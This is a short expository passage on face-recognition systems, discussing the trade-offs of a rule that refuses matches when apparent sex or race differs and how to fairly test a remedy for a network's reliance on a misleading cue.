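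Hancock and colleagues suggest another option, an explicit rule that refuses to match two faces if their apparent sex or race differs, though they leave it to public debate whether this would be desirable. The rule would prevent the surprising matches but add the errors of whatever program judges sex and race. Kairos labelled 8 of the 132 unaltered women as male, about 6%. If it labelled a woman as female in her passport photograph and male at the gate, the rule would reject her even if the rest of the system had recognised her. The rule could also reject people whose apparent sex has changed since their passport photograph, although the researchers caution that their alterations may not resemble the effects of hormones or surgery.

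A fair test of a remedy would use a condition that the training did not include but in which the original cue also fails. After training on negatives, for instance, a researcher could test the network on faces lit from below. The researcher should also measure accuracy on ordinary faces and how often the network confuses similar-looking people, since either could get worse while the score on negatives improves.
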